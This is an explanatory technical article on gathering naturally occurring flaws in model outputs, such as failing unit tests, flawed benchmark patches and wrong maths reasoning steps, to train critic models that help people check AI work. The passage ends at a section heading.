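# Collecting naturally occurring flaws in model outputs to train critics

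## What is a critic, and what does it learn from?

A critic is a language model that reads a task and the output of another model, called the generator, and points out what is wrong with the output. Developers build critics because checking a model's work by hand is slow and becomes harder as the work improves. Much of the training of chat models depends on such checking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the generator's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the generator learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people overlook a mistake, the training may reward it. A critic that points out the mistake should help them rate answers more accurately, which should in turn improve the generator.

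OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, is a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review code from ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a task that asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir_old" would also pass. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, warned that similarly named directories or symbolic links could defeat the check, and suggested a safer function. It also commented on other lines, where it overstated minor issues.

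A training example for a critic contains a task, an output, and some information about what, if anything, is wrong with the output. That information may be only a verdict (flawed or sound), or it may include a reference flaw, which is a written description of a known error that a person or program can check a critique against. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected both verdicts and written critiques for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the closest predecessor of the CriticGPT work. In one example, the task was to summarise the setting of a story, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The verdict was that the answer had a flaw, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

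Verdicts are quicker to collect, but a critic can get one right for the wrong reason. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models a mix of correct and buggy hardware designs to review. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41% of them.

### Inserted bugs and caught bugs

A natural flaw is an error that a generator made while trying to do the task. A planted flaw is one that a person, program or model inserted on purpose. CriticGPT learned mostly from planted flaws.

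OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had just found it in a code review, and this description became the reference flaw. OpenAI gave them a critic to use while they worked and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the code they had altered, three from models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

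McAleese and colleagues evaluated the trained critic on two sets of flawed code. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, in answers where a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. ChatGPT's own bugs were easier to find than the inserted ones, judging by how often unaided reviewers' critiques covered every serious problem. They were also less severe on average.

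On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On caught bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%.

### One hundred outputs

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, and 20 of them contain one flaw each. The prevalence of flaws, or the share of outputs that contain one, is 20%. A critic reads all 100 programs and reports a flaw in 24 of them. Assume that whenever it reports a flaw in a flawed program, it has identified the actual flaw.

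| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound programs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a critic that flagged every program would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%.

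Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the critic is used. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT, which they say was not suitable for deployment. By October 2025 the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day. Its developers gave up some recall for precision, because engineers stop reading a reviewer's comments if too many are false alarms. For a checker that only scores a generator's work during training, they would rather accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

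These figures are hard to obtain outside a worked example. Anthropic offers a similar product, Code Review, which posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines of code. InfoQ (2026) reports the company's claim that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect during internal use. That suggests high precision, if the engineers checked the findings they left unmarked. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody has a list of the bugs the tool missed.

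Prevalence affects precision even when the critic stays the same. Suppose the critic from the table checks a new batch in which 50 of the 100 programs are flawed, and performs just as well on each kind of program. It still finds four flaws in five and raises a false alarm on one sound program in ten. It now reports 45 flaws, 40 of them real, so its precision rises from 67% to 89%. This matters because researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, while real prevalence can be far from one half. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models misquoted or left out values when answering questions about tables. On the same questions, the share of responses with such an error ranged from under 6% to over 46%, depending on the model.

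So far the example has assumed that we know which programs are flawed. In practice, a person or another program has to label them. Suppose a reviewer marks 18 of the 100 programs as flawed, but 3 of those are sound. The reviewer also misses 5 of the 20 flawed programs, so 8 labels are wrong. These errors are called label noise, a term that also covers labels that put a real flaw in the wrong place, such as at line 30 when the mistake is at line 12.

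A few wrong labels can greatly distort results. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs, each with one correct design and one labeled buggy. In six pairs, the "buggy" design worked exactly like the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six mislabeled pairs accounted for half of all the bugs that the twelve models had apparently missed.

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the flaws a source collects and the flaws the generator makes. Suppose that 12 of the 20 flaws in the example crash the program at once and 8 show up only on unusual inputs. The reviewer finds all 12 crashes and 3 of the others. Removing the three sound programs that the reviewer marked by mistake leaves 15 correctly labelled examples. Crashes still make up 80% of these examples but only 60% of the generator's flaws, and a second reviewer with the same habits would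 not correct this difference.

OpenAI's caught bugs have this bias because a rater had to notice each one. That helps explain why other people found them easier too, and it means the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's errors in general were easy to spot. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in one of their tests, which contained only issues that people had already identified. If the reviewer reported something new, the test could not show whether it was right.

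### Why OpenAI planted its bugs

Although ChatGPT's unmodified answers contained plenty of faulty code, McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not relying on them to train OpenAI's critic.

A rater choosing between two critiques may favour the better written one, so a high preference rate can overstate how well the critic finds bugs. With a reference flaw, the rater can answer the narrower question of whether the critique mentioned that bug. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another more often on that question than on the others.

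Obscure claims are hard to check. If a critique says that a little-used library function behaves badly in a special case, a rater who has never used the library cannot easily tell whether the bug is real or invented. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but they still sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required. This makes estimates of precision less reliable.

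Recall is difficult to estimate because, to notice that a critique missed a serious bug, a rater must first find the bug, which is the job people needed the critic to do. Contractors who reviewed code unaided took a median of about fifty minutes per example and still caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did.

Finally, many answers have no serious flaw. In the invented batch above, 80 of the 100 programs are sound, and a critic learns little about finding bugs from a critique of sound code. Inserting a bug into a program guarantees that the critic has something to find.

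Any collection of natural flaws has to deal with these difficulties, and they mattered in practice at OpenAI, where critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. But the first three largely come from not knowing what is wrong with the output, and inserting a bug is only one way to know. The caught bugs also came with descriptions, because a rater had written down the problem. They weren't a representative sample, though, since they included only the bugs that raters had noticed.

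### The case for natural flaws

McAleese and colleagues list as a key limitation that inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make naturally. A critic trained on inserted bugs learns the contractors' idea of what a bug is. Before OpenAI added a search procedure that lengthened its critiques, CriticGPT had learned to ignore many types of error that contractors rarely inserted, and its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on caught ones.

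Mahmud offers the cleanest comparison of how hard real and planted bugs are to catch, because he used the same designs for both. For each of 42 designs, he had a real bug from a code-writing model and a planted one, which a program had made by changing a single operator. The twelve reviewer models had 504 chances to miss each kind of bug. They missed real bugs 28 times and planted ones 9 times. These numbers are small, but ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, every system tested also did worse on real mistakes in papers than on contradictions that a language model had inserted.

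In OpenAI's experience, by contrast, the inserted bugs were harder than the natural ones. This is probably because the bugs were planted differently. OpenAI paid experienced programmers to hide bugs from a critic, while Mahmud's planted bugs came from a mechanical edit. OpenAI also compared its inserted bugs with natural ones that somebody had already caught. Planted flaws can therefore be harder or easier than natural ones, and a developer who has only planted flaws cannot tell which.

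The most direct evidence on training comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained one small critic on real table-reading errors and another on errors inserted by simple rules. The critic trained on real errors beat the untrained model in every setting and raised the overall F1 score, which balances precision against recall, from about 70% to 78%. The critic trained on inserted errors improved most on the generator or dataset that had supplied its training material, and got worse on financial tables and on a different kind of generator. However, the same larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, labelled both the real training errors and the test set, which may have favoured the critic trained on real errors.

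However, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell bugs inserted by a language model from naturally occurring ones. This suggests that well-made planted bugs can look natural individually. It does not show whether a thousand of them contain the same mix of errors as a thousand real ones, which matters more for training a critic.

Planting errors also yields more training examples than collecting natural ones. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which trained a model to reason about audio, started from 50,000 questions. One sampling run of the base model yielded 4,100 usable examples built on its own wrong answers, while errors that another model wrote on request yielded 31,400. The planted errors also worked better in training, but the model being trained was a generator rather than a critic, so only the difference in yield applies to critics with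 any confidence.

Developers can collect more natural errors by choosing harder tasks. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, argue that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection under realistic conditions. They designed tasks hard enough that GPT-4 made errors in more than 60% of its answers, and had experts label and explain the errors. These errors are natural, but the choice of tasks introduces selection bias. Such collections remain scarce for code. For *Tricky²* (2026), a set of programs with both human and machine errors, the developers had models insert the machine errors as a baseline until datasets of natural ones become available.

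### Where natural flaws come from

Most of the material comes from five sources. Hidden tests, which are unit tests the author of the code did not see, expose programs that do not do what the task requires. Problems with a known answer expose reasoning that reaches a wrong one. Experts can read a sample of ordinary outputs and write down the errors they find. Users leave ratings, corrections and bug reports when something goes wrong. When a generator answers the same question several times and the answers contradict one another, at least one of them must be wrong.

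A failed test or a wrong answer shows only that the output is flawed, and someone still has to find the mistake, whereas an expert can write the reference description of the flaw directly. Comparing these sources fairly requires measuring the cost of each correctly labelled flaw, the amount of label noise, and the kinds of flaw each source misses.

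## How do failing unit tests supply flawed code?

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. When a generator's solution to a programming task fails such a test, the code probably contains a natural flaw, and nobody has to read it to find out. Thousands of programming tasks already come with tests, so developers can collect many flawed solutions quickly. Some of the labels are wrong, though, because some correct solutions fail and many wrong ones pass.

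### One function, six attempts

A short function that ChatGPT wrote shows how the process works. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, took the task from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. It asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function should return [2, 3]. ChatGPT's solution was essentially this:

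```
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The first two lines of the body find the common elements and sort them. The last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, presumably to remove repeats. Python sets don't keep their elements in order, so this can undo the sorting.

To collect flaws, a developer samples several solutions to the same task. Suppose the generator writes six. The first row below is ChatGPT's actual solution, and the other five are made-up examples of what else can happen.

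| Solution | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, which turns the sorted list into a set | Pass | Fail | Wrong output |
| The same code with other variable names | Pass | Fail | Duplicate |
| `sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)`, which keeps repeated elements | Pass | Fail | Wrong output |
| `set(l1).intersection(l2).sort()`, although sets have no sort method | Fail | Fail | Crash |
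| A loop through both sorted lists that never moves past a match | Fail | Fail | Timeout |
| `sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))` | Pass | Pass | Sound |

The developer then runs the tests. The visible tests are the ones available to the generator, in this case HumanEval's original tests. The hidden tests come from HumanEval+, a much larger set that Liu and colleagues built. One hidden test calls the function with [6, 8, 1] as both lists. The right answer is [1, 6, 8], but ChatGPT's function returns [8, 1, 6].

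The visible tests miss this by luck. Python's standard implementation stores a small set in a table with eight slots and places each small whole number by its remainder when divided by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come back in order, but 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6.

The developer keeps the five failures and also the correct solution, which will help locate the faults. The developer then removes duplicates, since otherwise the generator's most frequent mistake could fill the training set. A program can rename all variables in a standard way and compare the results, which catches the second row of the table but not the same mistake in differently organised code. Grouping solutions by the tests they fail catches more of these, but may merge different bugs that fail on the same inputs. Recording how many copies each bug had also helps, because once the duplicates are gone,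 a mistake the generator makes constantly looks as common as one it made once.

When a model attempts a set of problems twice, its flawed solutions can come from the same problems both times. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write one solution to each of 540 problems, then do so again. The first pass produced 56 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The second pass produced 54, all for problems that had already yielded a flawed solution in the first. A developer who wants varied flaws probably gains more from new tasks than from more attempts at old ones.

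Sorting the failures is mostly mechanical. A crash produces an error message with a line number, a wrong output differs from the expected one, and a timeout means the program was still running when the test software stopped it. A critic can add more in some categories than in others. Anyone who runs the crashing function above can see that something is wrong, but ChatGPT's function returns a plausible list, so a critic is more useful there.

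The failed test shows that ChatGPT's function goes wrong on [6, 8, 1], but not which line is at fault. To find the line, the developer can run the function next to the sound solution and compare values along the way. After the sorting line, ChatGPT's function holds [1, 6, 8], which is what the sound solution returns, so the mistake must come later. Replacing the last line with `return common_elements` makes the function correct, which confirms this. A person or a model can now write the reference flaw: the last line turns the sorted list into a set, which loses the order, so the function returns [8, 1, 6] for two copies of [6, 8, 1].

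Comparing intermediate values works less well on long programs, where a passing solution may use a different method and have no matching values. It works best when the passing solution closely resembles the failing one, as the generator's own corrected attempt often does. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. An agent's first patch (a proposed change to the code) checked the type of an argument unless the argument was missing or empty, and it failed a test that supplied an empty list. The revised patch skipped the check only when the argument was missing, and the test passed. The two versions differ only in that condition, so there is little doubt that the fault was there. However, McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs can be spread across a program and hard to explain, and they did not study such cases.

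### Failures that the visible tests miss

The most useful flawed solutions pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. If a solution fails a visible test, the generator or its user can find out by running the test, without a critic. People accept solutions that pass every visible test. To find the flaw in one, a critic has to think of an input that those tests leave out, as a good human reviewer does.

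Catching these flaws depends on hidden tests that are much more thorough than the visible ones. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which uses both sets to evaluate coding models, reports that HumanEval averages 10 tests per problem in its original version and 784 in its extended version. MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, averages 3 and 105.

Liu and colleagues generated those hundreds of tests automatically. They showed ChatGPT the correct solution to each problem with a few existing test inputs and asked it for difficult new ones. A program then made many variants of each input, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. They ran the correct solution on every input to get the expected output. When they tested 26 models' solutions on the extended HumanEval tests, the measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts per problem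 they counted. A reduced set with about 16 tests per problem was nearly as effective, so running the tests need not take much computation.

Dong used the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP as hidden tests. Of the 1,080 solutions from his two passes, 910 passed everything, 60 failed a visible test, and 110 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of those 110 failed because they never finished running. The visible tests exposed only 60 of the 170 faulty solutions, about a third. Dong points out that the other 110 don't represent all the model's errors, because the visible tests had already caught the easier ones. A critic's recall on these 110 is therefore likely to be lower than its recall on the generator's errors in general.

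He then had AI auditors read the task, the visible tests and the code, and decide whether to block the code. Three auditor models missed 57 of the 110 defects, even with several readings each. Two models then rated those 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the task description did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests checked. In an invented example, a task asks for the largest number in a list without saying what to return for an empty list. If the correct solution returns zero, a solution that raises an error fails the hidden test, although nothing in the task rules it out.

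Dong made this rating after the fact, outside the study's registered plan, and it reversed an earlier classification of the same cases. One rater was the AI agent that had designed and run the study, and the other was one of the auditors whose misses were being rated. No person checked the ratings. Other researchers' work gives them some outside support. Those researchers had named twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those tasks were among Dong's defects, and his raters had labelled nine of them unsettled.

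The raters considered that the task left the correct behaviour unsettled in 68 of all 110 defects, including 43 that at least one auditor flagged when Dong used more models and more readings. If the ratings are even roughly right, a large share of the defects from these popular benchmarks would make poor training examples, because they would teach a critic to report a flaw wherever a program differs from the official solution, even where the task leaves the choice open.

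Filtering test inputs solves only part of this. Liu and colleagues attached conditions to each problem, such as that a number must be positive, and threw out any test input that violated them. This removes inputs the function was never meant to handle, but it does not help when the input is valid and the description allows two answers.

### Sound code that fails

HumanEval's problems each require a single function, but coding agents work on whole projects. The best-known tests for that setting come from SWE-bench. Each task is a real issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code to resolve it. The hidden tests are those that the project's developers added with their own fix, plus older tests that check that everything else still works. The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so a correct solution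 that resolves the issue differently can fail.

OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, known as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

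In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In one problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, but the test file imports it, so any solution without it stops with an import error. The pipeline described above would file such a solution under crashes even if it were correct. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. For example, the original change in a problem from the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

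OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. But a developer who collects failures also draws mostly on problems that models fail, so 59.4% may be closer than 16% to the label noise in that collection.

When some tests are faulty, the share of failing solutions that are actually correct grows as generators improve. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have tests that a solution can pass only by guessing a hidden detail, and that every solution to those 20 fails. A generator that writes correct code half the time will fail on 60 tasks: the 20 faulty ones and 40 of the others. Ten of the 60 failing solutions, or 17%, are actually correct. A generator that writes correct code 90% of the time will fail on only 28 tasks, but 18 of those failing solutions, or 64%, are correct.

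OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' success rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. However, not all of these tasks produce false failures. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete solutions pass.

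Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations of AI models, also labels the older benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A developer could still use such benchmarks after filtering them, for example by dropping every task that no sampled solution has passed. This would remove many tasks with impossible tests, but it can miss some when a model has seen the official solution during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Because that solution passes, the filter keeps the task. Another model that follows the description without recalling Django's history will write sound code that fails the tests, and that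 code enters the collection as flawed.

A more reliable method is to have someone read each failed test and ask whether the task description requires the behaviour that the test checks. This brings back some of the human labour that the tests were meant to save.

### Flawed code that passes

Weak tests create the opposite error by letting flawed solutions pass. The developer labels such a solution sound, and a critic trained on it learns not to report a real bug. The solution can also mislead anyone who uses it as a correct reference to locate the fault in another solution.

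In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the developers' fix and the patches that agents had submitted. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked the original tests by hand. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, so an agent's patch passed even though it failed when only one input had missing values.

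Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the small program that SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log. For example, when a test's entry ran over two lines, the program read a comment as the test's name. These faults affected more than half of the tasks in each benchmark. In total, the researchers counted 345 wrong patches that the leaderboards had recorded as passes. Writing the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees, and running them took 300 hours on rented servers.

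A later paper, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used a more aggressive method and strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where *UTBoost* had found only 26 with inadequate tests. A model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. These planted errors served only to improve the tests. To limit false failures, the model also loosened any test that a correct alternative solution failed. *SWE-ABS* then retested 11,041 patches that the top 30 agents had written and that had passed the original tests. About one in five (2,184) failed.

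Each of these 2,184 patches is a possible training example of the most useful kind, but stronger tests again raise the question of what the task required. In one Django task, agents had to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left this out and failed a new test that used a number as the password. The researchers count this as an error because the Python function that starts the other program accepts only text for such settings. A reviewer could reasonably reply that the issue never mentions passwords that aren't text. Because the developers' fix is the standard for the new tests, incidental behaviour of the fix can become a requirement.

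A project's maintainers can judge such cases better than a test can. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that roughly half of the passing patches would not have been accepted. This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR measured by mixing in 47 unlabelled patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those.

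The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written. The study therefore shows that reviewers can find plenty of flaws in code that has passed, but not that half of all passes are false. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later agents may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. That rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two samples differ. METR's patches came from three projects and were not limited to problems that defeat strong models. A maintainer could also reject a working patch for its style, in which case METR would not count the test result as an error. Together, the results suggest that false failures are common among the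 failures that strong models still produce and rare among ordinary failures, though the claim about ordinary failures is a guess because it rests on only 27 issues.

### Tasks that come without tests

Most requests to coding agents don't include hidden tests. A developer who wants to collect failures from real use also has to produce the tests, and the obvious shortcut is to have a model write them.

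Tao and colleagues explain why the agent that wrote the code should not also write its tests. Suppose the agent fixes a function for ordinary lists but overlooks a bug that appears only when the list is empty. Because it overlooked that case, it also tests the function only with an ordinary list, and the test passes without exposing the bug.

Using a separate agent to write tests helps only if that agent writes them well. Tao and colleagues had an agent write a test for each task from the issue and the project's unrepaired code, without seeing the solution. They counted a test as successful if it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. Qwen 3.5, a mid-sized open model, succeeded in 22.2% of attempts before training and 62.2% after.

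They also measured how a second agent performed when it used the test results to revise its patches. Without any generated tests, that agent resolved 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Tests from the untrained model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%. The experiment was about repairing code, not training a critic, but a wrong test that misleads a repairing agent would also mislabel a training example.

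Failing tests are a reliable source of flawed code only for tasks where somebody has already written good tests. In practice, that means benchmarks, programming contests and well-maintained open-source projects. Flaws from these sources may differ from the ones a generator makes when a user's request is vague.

### Problems that are hard for people

OpenAI tried programming contests as a source of flawed code while developing CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues report broadly negative results, even though contests seem like an ideal source because they have thorough tests and very difficult problems.

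In one experiment, researchers used problems similar to those in DeepMind's CodeContests, a public collection from programming competitions. For each difficult problem, they sampled solutions from ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. A critic then wrote a critique of each solution. Contractors saw both solutions and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. On the hardest problems, they often couldn't tell. They did slightly better with the critiques, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

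McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve a problem this hard, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. The critic also couldn't find the bugs in failed solutions to problems hard enough to challenge people.

The experiment tested whether a critic could help people judge these solutions, not whether training on such failures would make a better critic. The critic was also an early version, about the size of GPT-4 and without the search procedure OpenAI later added. McAleese and colleagues expected the approach to become more attractive as models improved, which they have since done a great deal.

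On hard contest problems, the tests are a trustworthy way to tell whether a solution is flawed, but neither the contractors nor the critic could reliably explain the failures. Without an explanation, a developer has no reference flaw. The developer could still use the test results to reward a critic for correctly identifying which solutions are flawed, but a critic can learn to do that without finding the bug.

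### Flaws that functional tests leave out

Functional tests check what a program returns, so they provide little information about whether it is secure, fast or easy to maintain. In CriticGPT's "/safedir" example, a typical test would open a file inside the directory and then try to open one in an unrelated directory, and ChatGPT's function would pass both checks. Exposing the flaw requires a less obvious test, such as one that tries a similarly named directory or a symbolic link, and a person who thinks of writing that test has already found the flaw.

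A slow program fails a test only if it exceeds the time limit on that test's inputs. The third function in the table above searches the whole second list for every element of the first. If someone fixed its handling of repeats, it would pass every test with short lists. On two lists of 100,000 elements with no elements in common, it would need ten billion comparisons, while the solution in the last row would need a small fraction of that.

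Unit tests don't measure whether other people can read and change the code. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some working patches because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and GPT-5's patches had this problem more often than the Anthropic models' patches. If failed tests were the only source of flaws, a critic's training data would contain no examples of this kind, and clumsy or insecure code would be labelled as sound whenever it passed.

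## How do wrong final answers supply flawed reasoning?

Many problems in mathematics and data analysis have a single, known correct answer. When a generator works through such a problem step by step and reaches a different answer, its reasoning almost certainly contains a natural flaw. A program can compare the answers, so collecting flawed reasoning is about as easy as collecting code that fails its tests. But the comparison doesn't show which step went wrong, and it misses flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

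### A wrong answer about a cosine

The developer starts with problems that have known answers, called reference answers. The generator writes several worked solutions to each problem, and a program extracts each solution's final answer and compares it with the reference answer. The developer keeps the solutions with wrong answers, usually along with some that have right answers, because training a critic also requires examples of sound reasoning.

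*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° equals cos 568°. The right answer is 152. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, got it wrong. In outline, its solution began like this:

1. The cosine function repeats every 360°.
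2. Subtracting 360° from 568° leaves 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos (180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos (−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos (−28°) = cos 28°.

The mistake is in step 3. Cosine is indeed symmetric about 180°, but this means cos θ = cos (360° − θ), which would have given 152°. Step 4 is valid but starts from a wrong value.

A wrong final answer shows that at least one step contains a mistake, but not which one. As with failed tests, a critic trained only on whether answers are correct could succeed without learning to find the mistake, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

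Developers usually look for the first wrong step because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, it is debatable whether later steps that build on a mistake are correct. Labelling instructions have to settle such cases. Under those in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), for example, neither valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result nor a valid method that differs from the reference solution counts as an error.

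Reasoning models, which write long drafts before answering, often correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object to treating everything after the first error as invalid, since a later step may repair it. *InT* (2026) looks instead for the first critical error, a factual or logical error that the model never recovers from. This seems the better target for a critic of long drafts, which may otherwise learn to report slips that the generator later corrected.

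### Finding the step with rollouts

One way to find the first wrong step is to have a model finish the solution from different points. Each completion is called a rollout. If K rollouts start after a given step, the estimate for that step is the share of them that reach the right answer:

estimate = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / K

In the cosine problem, a model that continues from step 2 can still reach 152, but one that continues from step 3 will probably end at 28 unless it corrects the mistake. Math-Shepherd, an early version of this method, ran rollouts after every step and labelled a step sound if at least one rollout reached the correct answer.

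Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, which searches for the first wrong step with much less computation. It starts with rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any rollout succeeds, the first half is presumably sound and the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first half. In their illustration, a quarter of the rollouts after step 4 succeed, so the error must come later. Half succeed after step 6, but none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first wrong one.

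This procedure is a binary search, so the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A 16-step solution needs four checks instead of 16, which at eight rollouts per check is 32 completions instead of 128. OmegaPRM also reuses old rollouts as starting points for new searches. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million step labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step.

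Rollouts are often misleading, but the binary search assumes they never are. Suppose a step is sound, but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 20% of rollouts from that step reach the right answer. The probability that all eight rollouts fail, and the developer therefore labels the sound step as wrong, is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

One such result is enough to make a binary search fail, because once the search moves to the earlier half it never returns to the later one. In Luo and colleagues' illustration, the search has to continue past two points where the reasoning is still sound, after steps 4 and 6. If only 20% of completions from each point succeeded, the search would go wrong at one of them 31% of the time.

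The opposite error occurs when a completion recovers from a mistake. Suppose that 10% of completions after a wrong step fix it. At least one of eight rollouts will then succeed 57% of the time, and a single success is enough for the wrong step to be labeled correct.

More rollouts reduce one error but increase the other. With 32 rollouts, the sound step in the example would almost never fail all of them, but the wrong step would pass 97% of the time. Using a stronger model for the completions has a similar effect, with fewer failures from sound steps but more repairs of wrong ones. This may explain why *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that rollout labels matched human labels poorly, regardless of the number of rollouts or the model's capability.

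Luo and colleagues tried to limit both errors by choosing suitable problems. They ran 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 training problems and dropped those that the model always or never solved. But this keeps problems that the model solved only once in 32 attempts, and on such a problem, eight rollouts from a sound step can easily all fail.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that rollout labels are less accurate for early steps because the outcome is more uncertain. But many mistakes happen early. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall within the first four steps on the two easier sets of problems and between the second and sixth steps on the two harder ones.

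### Asking a model that knows the answer

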